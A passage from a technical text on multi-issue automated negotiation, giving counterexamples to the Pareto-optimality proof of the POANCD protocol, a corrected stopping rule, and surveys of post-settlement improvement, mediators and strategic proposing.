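Outcomes a and b both become initial agreements in round 2. The fringes are empty, so the agents have nothing to disclose, and the random draw picks a with probability 1/2. Yet b is better than a for the buyer and no worse for the seller.

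An extra rule closes this gap by having the agents drop, before the draw, any candidate that another candidate dominates. With that rule, the theorem is true for one issue, two agents and complete rankings. Any outcome that dominated the final agreement would have been among the disclosed outcomes or the initial agreements. In both cases, the candidates would have included something at least as good for both agents as that outcome, so the rule would have removed the final agreement before the draw.

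### A counterexample with three issues

The next example was worked out by hand from the published rules, using two rankings chosen to expose the gap in line 4, and does not come from the literature.

Issue A has the values 1, 2 and 3, and issues B and C have the values 1 and 2. The random device puts them in the order A, B, C. As before, 211 is the outcome with A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1, and 21· is the partial deal that leaves C open. The agents rank the twelve outcomes like this, from best to worst:

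- Agent 1: 221, 222, 212, **211**, **111**, 121, 112, 122, 311, 312, 321, 322
- Agent 2: 112, 311, **211**, **111**, 212, 121, 122, 221, 222, 312, 321, 322

Both agents prefer 211 to 111. Neither ranking has ties or incomparable outcomes, and both agents always propose the node with the best BPA, which the table gives in brackets.

| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Opened | New nodes |
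|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·· (221) | 1·· (112) | none | none |
| 2 | 1·· (111) | 3·· (311) | 1·· | 11·, 12· |
| 3 | 11· (111) | 11· (112) | 11· | 111, 112 |
| 4 | 111 | 112 | none | none |
| 5 | 12· (121) | 2·· (211) | 2·· | 21·, 22· |
| 6 | 22· (221) | 21· (211) | none | none |
| 7 | 21· (212) | 111 | 111, 21· | none |

In round 7, agent 2 proposes 111, which agent 1 had proposed in round 4, so 111 is an initial agreement. Agent 1 has just proposed 21·, which agent 2 had proposed in round 6, so POANCD's special rule applies. Agent 1 discloses 212, its BPA within 21·. Agent 2 ranks 212 just below 111 and refuses it.

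In the second phase, agent 1's fringe contains 112 and 3··, and agent 2's contains 12· and 22·. Each agent prefers 111 to every BPA in its own fringe, so neither discloses anything. The final agreement is still 111, which is not even weakly Pareto-optimal.

Agent 1 proposes 2·· in round 1, but it can't propose anything more specific in that branch until agent 2 has proposed 2·· too. That happens only in round 5, when the node 21· appears. In the meantime, the rules require agent 1 to make a proposal every round, so it moves on to outcomes it likes less and proposes 111 in round 4. Agent 1 therefore proposes the leaf containing 211 after it has proposed 111, which is the reverse of the order in line 4 of the proof.

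Li and colleagues make the same assumption when they justify the special rule. They argue that the agent that discloses its BPA cannot prefer the BPA to the agreement, because if it did, it would have proposed the partial deal first. But agent 1 prefers both outcomes within 21· to 111. If agent 1 had disclosed 211 instead of 212, agent 2 would have accepted.

### Acyclic CP-nets and weighted sums

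One could reply that agent 2's preferences are unusual. When B = 1, its preferred value of C depends on A, since it ranks 112 above 111 but 211 above 212. Its preferred value of A also depends on C, since it ranks 311 above 111 but 112 above 312. Only a CP-net with a cycle can express these preferences. Li and colleagues leave cyclic preferences to future work, saying that a node may then have more than one BPA. But in a complete ranking without ties, every node has exactly one.

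The gap also appears with rankings that fit acyclic CP-nets:

- Agent 1: 221, 222, **211**, 212, **111**, 121, 112, 122, 311, 321, 312, 322
- Agent 2: 112, 312, 212, **211**, **111**, 311, 121, 221, 321, 122, 222, 322

The agents make the same proposals in all seven rounds. This time, agent 1's BPA within 21· is 211, so it discloses 211 and agent 2 adds it to the initial agreements. POANCD then draws at random between 111 and 211, although both agents prefer 211. Dropping dominated candidates before the draw would prevent POANCD from choosing 111 here.

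It would not be enough with weighted sums, the simplest preferences in common use. Suppose there are only two issues, A and B, with three values each. Agent 1 puts weight 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, and agent 2 does the reverse. Multiplied by 8 to avoid fractions, their scores are:

| Value | Score for agent 1 | Score for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A = 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A = 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 2 | 0 |
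| B = 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B = 3 | 0 | 6 |

If the tree fixes A first, the agents need six rounds:

| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2· | 1· | none |
| 2 | 1· | 3· | 1· |
| 3 | 11 | 13 | none |
| 4 | 12 | 2· | 2· |
| 5 | 21 | 23 | none |
| 6 | 22 | 12 | 12 |

They agree on 12, which is worth 4 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. Outcome 23 is worth 6 to each.

When the first phase ends, agent 1 still has 23 in its fringe, and agent 2 would accept it. But agent 1 can't disclose 23, because it prefers 23 to 12 and may disclose only outcomes that it finds equal to 12 or incomparable with it. Li and colleagues state that an agent's fringe can't contain an outcome the agent prefers to an initial agreement, which explains why their second phase has no way to disclose one.

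Letting agents disclose preferred outcomes too would solve this case, but it would not fix the first three-issue example, because agent 1 had already proposed 21· and so no longer had that branch in its fringe.

Examples like these show that the theorem is false, but they don't show that POANCD usually fails. Nobody appears to have measured how often random or realistic preferences lead to a dominated agreement.

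### Outcomes that the second phase misses

The second phase can also fail by itself, after the first has done its job. This requires outcomes that an agent can't compare.

Suppose issue A has two values and issue B has four. Agent 1 prefers 1 to 2 on A and lower numbers on B, and neither preference depends on the other issue, so its CP-net has no links. Agent 1 prefers 13 to 14, for example, but it can't compare 13 with 22, because 13 is better on A and 22 is better on B. Agent 2 ranks all eight outcomes in the order 14, 24, 23, 22, 13, 12, 11, 21, which fits an acyclic CP-net.

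Since agent 1 may put nodes with incomparable BPAs in either order, the first phase can go like this:

| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1· | 1· | 1· |
| 2 | 11 | 14 | none |
| 3 | 12 | 2· | none |
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The initial agreement, 13, is weakly Pareto-optimal. Agent 1 prefers only outcomes 11 and 12 to it, and agent 2 ranks both below 13.

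In the second phase, agent 1 has 2· in its fringe. Its BPA there is 21, which it can't compare with 13, so it discloses 21. This is agent 2's least favourite outcome, so agent 2 keeps 13. Agent 2 prefers 22 to 13 and would have taken it. Agent 1 can't compare 22 with 13 either, so 22 dominates 13 under the definition of Pareto-optimality in Li and colleagues' paper. But agent 1 likes 21 better than 22, and each node yields only its BPA, so agent 1 does not disclose 22.

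### A stopping rule that works

POANCD stops as soon as both agents have proposed the same complete outcome, whatever else remains in the tree. A safer rule lets the agents go on proposing and expanding nodes after that. Every complete outcome that both have proposed counts as an agreement, and an agreement ω can become final only if it meets three conditions:

1. Neither agent has an unproposed node whose BPA it prefers to ω.
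2. The agents have expanded every partial deal that both of them have proposed.
3. No other agreement is better than ω for both agents.

Any final agreement is then weakly Pareto-optimal. To prove this for agents with complete rankings, suppose that ω meets conditions 1 and 2 but both agents prefer some outcome ω′. Consider the leaf that contains ω′ at that moment. Each agent ranks its BPA at this leaf at least as high as ω′, and therefore above ω. By condition 1, both agents have already proposed the leaf. By condition 2, it can't be a partial deal, since the agents would have expanded it. The leaf is therefore ω′ itself, which both agents have proposed, so ω′ is an agreement. Condition 3 then prevents ω from becoming final.

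The proof depends only on the tree as it stands when the agents stop, so it doesn't matter when a node appeared or in what order the agents made their proposals.

The tree is finite, so at least one agreement must eventually meet conditions 1 and 2. If another agreement is better for both agents, it meets them too, because any node that an agent prefers to the better agreement it also prefers to the worse one. The agents can therefore move to the better agreement and repeat the comparison until no other agreement is better for both.

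In the first three-issue example, the new rule adds two rounds. After round 7, the agents expand 21· into 211 and 212. Agent 1 proposes 212 and then 211, and agent 2 proposes them in the opposite order, so both outcomes become agreements in round 9. Outcome 211 beats 111, so 111 is eliminated. Both 211 and 212 are Pareto-optimal. Agent 1 prefers 212 and agent 2 prefers 211, so a random draw can decide between them. The weighted-sum example needs one extra round, in which 22 and 23 become agreements and 23 eliminates 12.

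A stricter version of the rule also handles ties. In this version, condition 1 requires every unproposed node to have a BPA that its agent likes strictly less than ω, and condition 3 requires that no other agreement dominate ω. If ω′ dominates ω, each agent's BPA at the leaf containing ω′ is at least as good as ω, so both agents must have proposed that leaf, and the rest of the proof is the same. The final agreement is Pareto-optimal, not just weakly so, and the agents no longer need to exchange equally good outcomes.

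Li and colleagues presented POANCD at the 2011 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and do not appear to have published a correction or a reply to any criticism of the proof. A year later, two of them, Li and Vo, did use a sound stopping rule in *Choosing Combinatorial Social Choice by Heuristic Search*, for a related problem in which one program chooses an outcome for a whole group. That paper uses the same kind of tree and the same best possible outcomes as POANCD but does not mention it.

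In the SC\* method, each agent gives every outcome a penalty, with lower penalties for outcomes it prefers. One version finds each agent's lowest possible penalty at a node and scores the node by the highest of these. The program always expands the node with the lowest score and stops only when a complete outcome comes first in the queue. Fixing another issue can never lower a node's score, so nothing below the remaining nodes can have a lower score than that outcome. If a partial deal and a complete outcome tie, the program expands the partial deal first.

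### The cost of the extra search

The new stopping rule requires more proposals, comparisons and disclosure than POANCD's original one. Once they have an agreement, the agents must tell each other after each round whether they still have a node they prefer to it. They must also compare the agreements they reach. The experiments on POANCD used the original rule, so they don't show how much work the new one would take.

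Results for SC\* suggest that a sound rule can be affordable. In Li and Vo's experiments, with 5,000 runs for each number of two-valued issues, the average search grew much more slowly than the number of outcomes:

| Issues | Possible outcomes | Nodes visited by SC\* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 94.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 200.7 |

With 15 issues, comparing all the outcomes directly took more than 200 times as long as SC\*. But SC\* is a central program that can read every agent's penalties and combine them into one score. Two agents with private preferences have to go through their separate lists, which may take much longer.

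A quick test added at the end of POANCD could not replace the extra search in every case. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given outcome is Pareto-optimal for a group of agents with CP-nets is co-NP-complete, even with two agents, acyclic networks, two-valued issues and at most three parents per issue. The paper counts one outcome as dominating another only if every agent prefers it, so this result concerns weak Pareto-optimality.

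If an agreement is not Pareto-optimal, a short proof can show this by giving a better outcome and, for each agent, a path of one-issue improvements that leads to it. No short proof is known that works in general for showing that an agreement is Pareto-optimal, and no method can decide every case quickly unless P = NP. This holds even for a mediator that can read both agents' CP-nets, so the difficulty does not come from keeping preferences private.

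*Finding* some weakly Pareto-optimal outcome is easy by comparison. Lukasiewicz and Malizia point out, in their proof that one always exists for acyclic CP-nets, that any agent's favourite outcome is weakly Pareto-optimal because that agent prefers nothing else to it. It is harder to certify that a compromise between the two agents' favourites is optimal. A protocol could easily guarantee optimality by always choosing agent 1's favourite, but agent 2 would have little reason to take part.

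### Incomparable outcomes and the definition of Pareto-optimality

For agents that can't compare all outcomes, the theorem has a problem that no change to the protocol can solve. Suppose there are four outcomes, x, y, z and w. Agent 1 prefers x to y and z to w, and can't compare any other pair. Agent 2 prefers y to z and w to x, and can't compare any other pair.

By the stricter definition of Pareto-optimality that Li and colleagues use for incomparable outcomes, every outcome is dominated:

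| Outcome | Dominated by | Agent that prefers the change | Agent that can't compare the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | w | agent 2 | agent 1 |
| w | z | agent 1 | agent 2 |
| z | y | agent 2 | agent 1 |
| y | x | agent 1 | agent 2 |

No outcome is Pareto-optimal, so no protocol can find one. Agents that kept making Pareto improvements would go from x to w, z and y and then return to x.

The cycle depends on counting an agent as consenting to a switch between two outcomes it can't compare. Under the ordinary definition, none of the four switches is a Pareto improvement, so all four outcomes would be Pareto-optimal.

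Acyclic CP-nets rule out this extreme case. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every such network has one outcome that the agent prefers to all others. If agent 1 has such a favourite, that outcome is Pareto-optimal even by the stricter definition, because any other outcome is worse for agent 1. In the four-outcome example, agent 1 has no single favourite because it prefers nothing to x or to z and can't compare the two.

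If each agent has a favourite outcome, a Pareto-optimal outcome exists, but a series of changes can still leave an agent worse off. In the example with eight outcomes, agent 1 can't compare 13 with 22, or 22 with 14, while agent 2 prefers 22 to 13 and 14 to 22. The changes from 13 to 22 and from 22 to 14 therefore both count as improvements under the stricter definition. Together they take agent 1 from 13 to 14, which has the same value on A and a worse one on B.

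## What a step-by-step improvement phase can guarantee

POANCD's second phase is a single exchange, in which each agent discloses some outcomes and the other may pick one. Agents could instead replace their current deal each time they find a Pareto improvement. If they stop only when no Pareto improvement remains, the final deal is Pareto-optimal, however poor the initial agreement was. But they have to find each improvement, and the process may take a great many steps.

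### Post-settlement settlements

The idea comes from negotiations between people. Howard Raiffa suggested that parties should keep negotiating after signing a deal, and his *Post-settlement settlements* (1985) gave the practice its name. The signed deal stays in force unless every party accepts a better one. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes the practice as a pause between reaching an agreement and carrying it out.

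Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on the sale of a house, and the buyer would pay up to $3,000 more to move in a month earlier. If leaving early would cost the seller $1,000, they can bring the date forward and raise the price by $2,000, and each gains $1,000. If they can't agree on the new price, the original sale goes ahead.

The signed deal thus sets each party's reservation value for the second negotiation. Because the parties can fall back on this deal, searching for a better one is worthwhile at much lower odds of success, as in the earlier calculation for s and q. This safety may also make them more willing to reveal their priorities, although they still have to divide whatever the new deal adds.

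People seem reluctant to improve an agreement once they have reached it. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* reports preliminary results from 605 two-party negotiations, in which only 20.8% of the negotiators who had reached an inefficient compromise entered a post-settlement phase to improve it. A protocol for software agents can make this phase automatic.

### Why repeated improvements end at a Pareto-optimal outcome

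Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, study agents that exchange indivisible items. Each item is in effect an issue, and the issue's value is the agent that gets the item. The agents make a change only if it is a Pareto improvement. Endriss and colleagues prove that if the agents continue until no such change is left, they always end at a Pareto-optimal allocation.

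1. Every change makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, so it raises the sum of the agents' utilities.
2. The agents therefore never return to an earlier outcome. Since Ω is finite, they must stop after at most |Ω| − 1 changes.
3. Suppose they stop at ω, but ω is not Pareto-optimal. Then some ω′ is a Pareto improvement on ω, so another change was available and they had no reason to stop.

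The proof doesn't depend on the outcomes being allocations of items, so it applies to any finite Ω and any number of agents. It also works for agents that only rank outcomes, if each outcome's place in the ranking serves as its utility. But the agents must either be able to compare all outcomes or refuse changes they can't evaluate. In the earlier example with outcomes x, y, z and w, agents that accepted incomparable outcomes cycled back to an outcome they had already left.

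If the agents can move from any outcome to any other, no early choice can trap them at a dominated outcome, so the order in which they find improvements doesn't affect the guarantee. If they run out of time, the deal they hold is at least as good for each of them as the initial agreement, apart from any loss through delay.

The initial agreement limits which deals the agents can reach. From s, worth 55 to the buyer and 45 to the seller, they can reach only r and q. From t, worth 30 and 90, they can't move because t is already Pareto-optimal. An uneven initial agreement may therefore stay uneven. If several improvements are available, they can lead to different final deals, so the agents may disagree about which improvement to take.

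### Changes that leave one agent indifferent

Suppose the agents hold s and find r first. Moving from s to r raises the buyer's utility from 55 to 60 and the seller's from 45 to 60. The agents then find q, which would give the buyer 80 and leave the seller at 60. The phase ends at q if the seller accepts any change that doesn't lower its utility. If the seller accepts only changes that raise its utility, it refuses q and the phase ends at r, which q dominates.

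If the agents had found q first, even the stricter seller would have accepted it, because q is worth 15 more to the seller than s. The result can therefore depend on the order of the search when every agent must gain from every change. The agents stop when no outcome is strictly better for all of them, which guarantees only a weakly Pareto-optimal deal.

Endriss and colleagues point out that their proof would fail with this stricter rule. Their agents are willing to give away an item that is worth nothing to them without asking for anything in return. Endriss and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for doing without money.

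A payment from the buyer could give the seller a reason to agree. If the utilities in the example were dollars, the buyer could pay the seller $1 to move from r to q. They would then have $79 and $61, and both would gain.

Endriss and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can pay each other any amount. If the agents keep making changes that benefit everyone involved after payments, they end at the highest total utility. Suppose agent 1 holds an item worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. Giving the item to agent 2 raises total utility by 3, and a payment of 5.50 to agent 1 splits this gain equally. Without payments, agent 1 keeps the item, which is Pareto-optimal because losing it would leave agent 1 worse off.

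The result with payments assumes that the agents always have enough money and don't lose a profitable exchange by understating their interest in it to get a better price.

### Changing one issue at a time

A protocol may allow only small changes, so that the agents have fewer to consider. A deal over 100 two-valued issues differs from 100 other deals in exactly one issue, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 other deals in total. If agents may change only one issue at a time, they can get stuck at a dominated outcome. Here is an example with two yes/no issues:

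| Outcome | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 70 | 40 |
| 01 | 40 | 70 |
| 11 | 80 | 80 |

Starting from 00, agent 2 loses 10 points if only the first issue changes, and agent 1 loses 10 points if only the second changes. Agent 2 would veto the first change and agent 1 would veto the second, so the search stops at 00. Changing both issues together would give each agent 30 more points than it gets at 00.

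In this example, each change is worth more once the agents have made the other one. But the same trap can occur when preferences are weighted sums. The laptop buyer and seller fall into it if they agree on six-week delivery and a three-year warranty, a deal worth 0.2 to each. Changing only the delivery lowers the seller's value to 0, and changing only the warranty lowers the buyer's to 0. Changing both gives each of them 0.8.

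The weighted-sum example in which POANCD failed has the same problem. The agents ended with outcome 12, worth 4 and 5, although outcome 23 was worth 6 to each. Every outcome that differs from 12 in only one issue is worse for one of the agents, so adding an improvement phase that changed one issue at a time would not have helped.

An agent could accept a temporary loss in the hope of a later gain, but *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2011) gives two reasons it may refuse. The loss is permanent if the other agent never proposes the next change. An agent with limited computing power may also be unable to look far enough ahead to find the changes that would make up for the loss.

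Whether the caution is justified depends on the other agent's preferences. If agent 2 lets the deal change from 00 to 10, agent 1 will want to continue to 11, because that raises its utility from 70 to 80. But if the seller agrees to quick delivery first, the buyer has its favourite deal, worth 1.0, and will refuse to shorten the warranty. An agent that knows only its own preferences can't tell which case it is in. Voting on both changes as a package removes the risk.

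Payments can also help agents who are stuck. In the laptop example, quick delivery raises the buyer's utility by 0.8 and lowers the seller's by 0.2, so both gain if the buyer pays the seller an amount between the two. The seller can then pay the buyer to accept a shorter warranty. Endriss and colleagues prove that changing one item at a time is always enough if payments are possible and each agent's utility is the sum of its values for the separate items.

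When the items are worth more together, payments may not be enough. In one of their examples, agent 1 holds two items:

| Agent that gets item 1 | Agent that gets item 2 | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | agent 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| agent 2 | agent 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| agent 1 | agent 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| agent 2 | agent 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Giving agent 2 either item alone lowers the agents' combined value, so no payment could make both better off. If agent 1 gives up both items at once for a payment of 7.5, each agent gains 0.5.

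Endriss and colleagues also identify a case in which single-item changes are enough to maximize total utility without money. Each item is worth either 1 or 0 to each agent, and an agent's utility is the sum of the values of its items. If total utility is below its maximum, some agent holds an item that is worth 0 to it but 1 to another agent. Handing that item over makes no agent worse off, so the agents can continue until every item that anyone values is held by an agent that values it.

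### Why every kind of change may be necessary

A moderately larger set of changes, such as all changes to two or three issues, is not always enough to reach a Pareto-optimal allocation. Endriss and colleagues prove that for any change between two agents, there are preferences and a starting point for which that change is the only way to reach one.

Let A be the starting allocation and A′ the one that results from the change. Agent 1 gets utility 1 from the items it would hold under A′ and 0 from any other set. Agent 2 gets utility 1 from the items it would hold under either A or A′ and 0 from any other set. Agents 1 and 2 then get utilities of 0 and 1 under A, 1 and 1 under A′, and 0 and 0 under every other allocation. Only A′ is a Pareto improvement on A, so a protocol that forbids the direct change leaves the agents at A.

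These agents distinguish only between good and bad sets of items, so a complex change can be necessary even when preferences are very simple. The theorem also holds when having more items never makes an agent worse off.

The theorem has an exception for larger groups. Suppose agent 1 gives an item to agent 2 while agent 3 gives another to agent 4. These exchanges involve separate pairs, so the agents can make them one after the other instead of combining them. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues stated the theorem without this exception in *On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* (2003) and corrected the mistake in their later paper.

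With 100 two-valued issues, there are 4,950 ways to change exactly two issues and 161,700 ways to change exactly three. Software agents could check all of these and would easily escape from a trap like 00. If they found no improvement, they still couldn't rule out one that required changing four issues at once. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how often realistic preferences require such large changes.

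### How many steps the agents may need

Even if single-item changes do lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome, there may be far more of them than there are items. Dunne gives an example with four items and two agents. Agent 2's utility is always 0, so it objects to nothing. Agent 1's utility depends on the items it holds:

| Number of changes | Items agent 1 holds | Utility to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
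| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 4 | 8 |

Any set that isn't in the table is worth 0 to agent 1. At each step, only one single-item change raises agent 1's utility, so the agents must follow the table from top to bottom. Agent 1 receives item 1, gives it back and then receives it again. It ends with three items after seven changes, but the agents could have transferred all three at once.

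Coding theorists call this kind of sequence a snake in the box, and they have shown that it can be very long. Dunne uses their result to prove that, for two agents and m ≥ 7 items, a path of single-item Pareto improvements may need at least

(77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2

changes, even when it is the shortest such path. That is 306 changes for 10 items and 315,390 for 20. For larger groups, Dunne proves a similar result about the number of participants. A change that k agents could make together in one step may take exponentially many steps if at most k − 1 of them can take part in each.

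Dunne concedes that the utilities in these constructions are highly artificial. Paths can still be exponentially long under less artificial preferences, where extra items never hurt an agent, although the bounds are slightly weaker.

A path can be this long only if the agents distinguish a very large number of utility levels. If two agents score outcomes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, each Pareto improvement raises the sum of their scores by at least 0.001. The sum can't exceed 2, so the agents make at most 2,000 changes, however many issues there are. Agents with finer scores could set a similar limit by accepting only improvements that raise at least one agent's score by 0.001 or more, though they might then miss smaller improvements.

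The limit applies only to changes the agents make. They may have to consider many more outcomes to find each change, or to confirm that none is left. As the results on CP-nets showed, testing a single deal for optimality can be hard even for someone who knows both agents' preferences.

### A mediator that moves the agents step by step

When preferences are private, a trusted mediator can question both agents and combine the answers without passing them on. Vo and Padgham propose such a mediator for negotiations in which each issue affects an agent's utility independently of the others.

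The mediator first handles the issues that have a finite set of values. The agents give it their utility functions for these issues, and it directly calculates a good combination, for example the one with the highest product of utilities. It then holds these values fixed and improves the remaining issues, such as price or quantity, in small steps.

For the small steps, the mediator asks each agent for its gradient at the current tentative deal, meaning the direction in which a small change would raise that agent's utility fastest. An agent doesn't have to know its whole utility function to answer. The mediator then proceeds as follows:

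1. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, any small change that helps one agent hurts the other, so the mediator stops.
2. If the angle between them is less than 90°, it moves the deal in the direction halfway between them, provided that this stays within the allowed range of values.
3. Otherwise, it keeps one agent's utility constant and looks for the change that helps the other most. It keeps track of past gains so that the same agent doesn't always benefit.
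4. It asks for new gradients at the new deal and repeats the process.

The halfway direction works because its angle to each gradient is half the angle between them. If the gradients are 80° apart, the halfway direction lies 40° from each, so a small enough step helps both agents. The same holds for any angle below 180°, but the more the agents disagree, the less each gains from a step in that direction.

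Small steps avoid the two-issue trap here because Vo and Padgham assume concave utility functions, which means roughly that each additional unit of what an agent wants adds no more utility than the one before. Suppose some distant deal x′ is strictly better than the current deal x for both agents. With concave utilities, a deal one tenth of the way from x to x′ gives each agent at least one tenth of the gain. So if a large step improves the deal for both agents, some small step does too. A yes/no issue has no intermediate values, so this argument doesn't apply to the trap at 00.

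Vo and Padgham state that if the sequence of deals is bounded, it converges to a weakly Pareto-optimal deal. This guarantee is weaker than the one for finite Ω, and the deals may approach the final one without reaching it in a fixed number of steps.

The choice of the first tentative deal affects how the gains are divided. If the mediator started at one agent's favourite outcome, it could find no improvement, even if that outcome was terrible for the other agent. Vo and Padgham therefore have the mediator ask both agents about several values for each issue and choose one that they rate about equally.

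### Splitting a large negotiation into parts

A mediator may be able to avoid searching all the outcomes even when issues depend on each other. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) represents yes/no issues as points in a graph and joins two points if the value of one issue depends on the other for either agent. The mediator looks for a few issues whose removal would split the graph into separate parts.

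In one example, a single issue links a group of four issues to a group of three, so an exhaustive search over all eight issues covers 2⁸ = 256 outcomes. The mediator instead sets the linking issue to "no" and finds the best values for each group separately, which takes 2⁴ + 2³ = 24 evaluations. It then does the same with the linking issue set to "yes" and chooses the better of the two results, for a total of 48 evaluations.

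The number of linking issues matters most, because the mediator has to try every combination of their values. Robu and Klein tested three kinds of graph with 50 issues and 50 dependencies:

| How the dependencies are arranged | Linking issues | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| a few issues have very many dependencies ("scale-free") | 2 to 4 | 60,669 |
| most dependencies are between neighbouring issues ("small-world") | 4 to 5 | 142,336 |
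| dependencies are random | 8 to 10 | 806,912 |

An exhaustive search would take 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) evaluations. Even with random dependencies, splitting reduced the work by a factor of more than a billion. Graphs with more dependencies per issue are harder to split, and if nearly every issue depends on every other, the method offers almost no advantage.

Robu and Klein ran complete searches for scale-free graphs with up to 200 issues. For 500, 1,000 and 2,000 issues, they estimated the number of evaluations without completing the searches. They also split graphs with up to 10,000 issues, about 2.5% of which were linking issues. At 10,000 issues, that would be about 250 linking issues with 2²⁵⁰ combinations of values. These are far too many to try one by one, so the mediator might be able to split a graph of this size but not find the best deal.

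The mediator in this method looks for the highest total utility, which is a stricter goal than Pareto-optimality. But moving to that outcome from an initial agreement may leave one agent worse off. In the earlier table, q has the highest total, but moving from t to q would lower the seller's utility by 30. Robu and Klein allow a payment alongside the deal, so the agent that gains can compensate the other.

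Without payments, an improvement phase must reject any outcome that leaves an agent worse off than the initial agreement. This complicates the splitting, because an agent's total utility depends on all the parts together. A second version of the method handles this by keeping every Pareto-optimal combination within each part, not just the one with the highest total, and then merging them. The agents could choose an improvement on their initial agreement from the merged list. This version needs only comparisons between outcomes, not utilities, but it took about 4 to 5.5 times as many queries.

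### Lowering the joint cost under individual limits

*Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (Amar, 2026) describes a procedure that sets a fixed limit for each participant instead of requiring that nobody lose from a change. It appeared in October 2026 as part of an AI-assisted addendum to a 2018 thesis on trip planning. Travellers choose between routes, and a traveller's cost rises when others use the same roads. Each traveller's limit is a ceiling, the highest cost it will accept.

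The procedure starts with a plan that keeps every traveller within their ceilings. It goes through a list of complete plans and takes the first one that also respects the ceilings, changes the routes of at most two travellers and has a lower total cost. It then goes through the whole list again, comparing each plan with the new one, and stops when none qualifies.

Amar proved that the procedure always stops at a local optimum, a plan whose total cost no single permitted change can lower without breaking a ceiling. The argument is much like that of Endriss and colleagues' theorem. The procedure must stop because each new plan has fewer cheaper plans on the list than the one before. Amar checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

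The changes are not always Pareto improvements. Suppose two travellers start with costs of 10 and 8, which are also their ceilings:

| Plan | Cost to traveller A | Cost to traveller B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting plan | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| after the first change | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| after the second change | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The second change raises A's cost from 6 to 9. Under Raiffa's rule, A could veto this change and keep its cost at 6. Amar's procedure allows the change because 9 is below A's ceiling of 10. The last plan is a Pareto improvement on the starting plan but not on the plan before it. A traveller that agrees to a ceiling above its starting cost may even end up worse off than at the start.

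A Pareto improvement, however, always lowers the total cost and never breaks a ceiling, so when the procedure stops, no permitted change is a Pareto improvement. If the procedure could change any number of routes at once, its final plan would be Pareto-optimal. With at most two, it can stop while a plan with a lower total cost still exists. Amar gives an example in which only a simultaneous change by three travellers lowers the total cost.

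Amar tested the procedure on 48 artificial road networks with 4, 6 or 8 travellers, using two starting plans for each. In 92 of the 96 cases, it found the lowest total cost possible within the ceilings. But many cases were easy. The starting plan was already the best one in 30 of them, and in 20 of these no other plan stayed within the ceilings. A search that chose at random among the permitted improvements reached the lowest cost almost as often, in 93.1% of its runs. In one of the four failures, eight travellers stopped at a total cost of 16, although they could have reached 14 if five of them had changed routes.

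Amar also tried a reconstruction of the thesis's older method, which lets travellers exceed their ceilings during the negotiation and checks only the final plan. In 40 of the 96 cases, that plan broke someone's ceiling, so the travellers returned to the starting plan. The method found the lowest permitted cost in 46 cases, compared with 54 when it had to respect the ceilings throughout. Allowing temporary losses made the method less successful overall, but it can still lead to a good result. In a ten-traveller example from the thesis, two travellers were above their starting costs after the first round and three after the second, but none were at the end, and the total cost fell from 320 to 282.

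## Whether self-interested agents would follow both phases

Even with a sound stopping rule, POANCD guarantees a Pareto-optimal agreement only if both agents propose nodes in their true order of preference and disclose ties truthfully. Neither agent can check whether the other does this, because each knows only its own preferences. Li and colleagues define a rational agent only by which replacements it accepts, not by which nodes it proposes or which outcomes it discloses. They expect it to propose the best option still open to it. But a proposal also affects which other outcomes become agreements and when, so an agent can sometimes do better by proposing a different option.

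### Proposing out of order

With a single issue, POANCD's first phase closely resembles the Rational Compromise rule and the similar procedure in Brams and Kilgour's *Fallback Bargaining*. Suppose the issue has four values, which agent 1 ranks a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks c, b, d, a. If both agents are honest, they propose a and c in round 1 and both propose b in round 2, so they agree on b.

Agent 2 can do better by proposing d before b:

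| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | none |
| 2 | b | d | none |
| 3 | c | b | b, c |

Both b and c become initial agreements. Neither agent has any ties to disclose, so a random draw decides. Agent 2 gets its favourite, c, half the time and b otherwise, but it would have got b every time if it had been honest. Agent 1 can't prevent this, because even if it knows agent 2's order in advance, it can do no better than propose a, b and c. So when the agents know each other's rankings, these two orders are an equilibrium, and honest play by both is not.

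The result is still Pareto-optimal, since agent 1 prefers b and agent 2 prefers c. But agent 2 doesn't normally know agent 1's ranking, and a wrong guess can leave both agents worse off. If agent 1 ranks the outcomes a, b, d, c, it proposes d in round 3, and the draw is between b and d. Both agents prefer b to d, and honest play would have led to b.

Let π be the probability that agent 2 assigns to the ranking a, b, c, d, and suppose that a, b, d, c is the only other possibility. Proposing out of order then pays if

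π[u₂(c) − u₂(b)] > (1 − π)[u₂(b) − u₂(d)].

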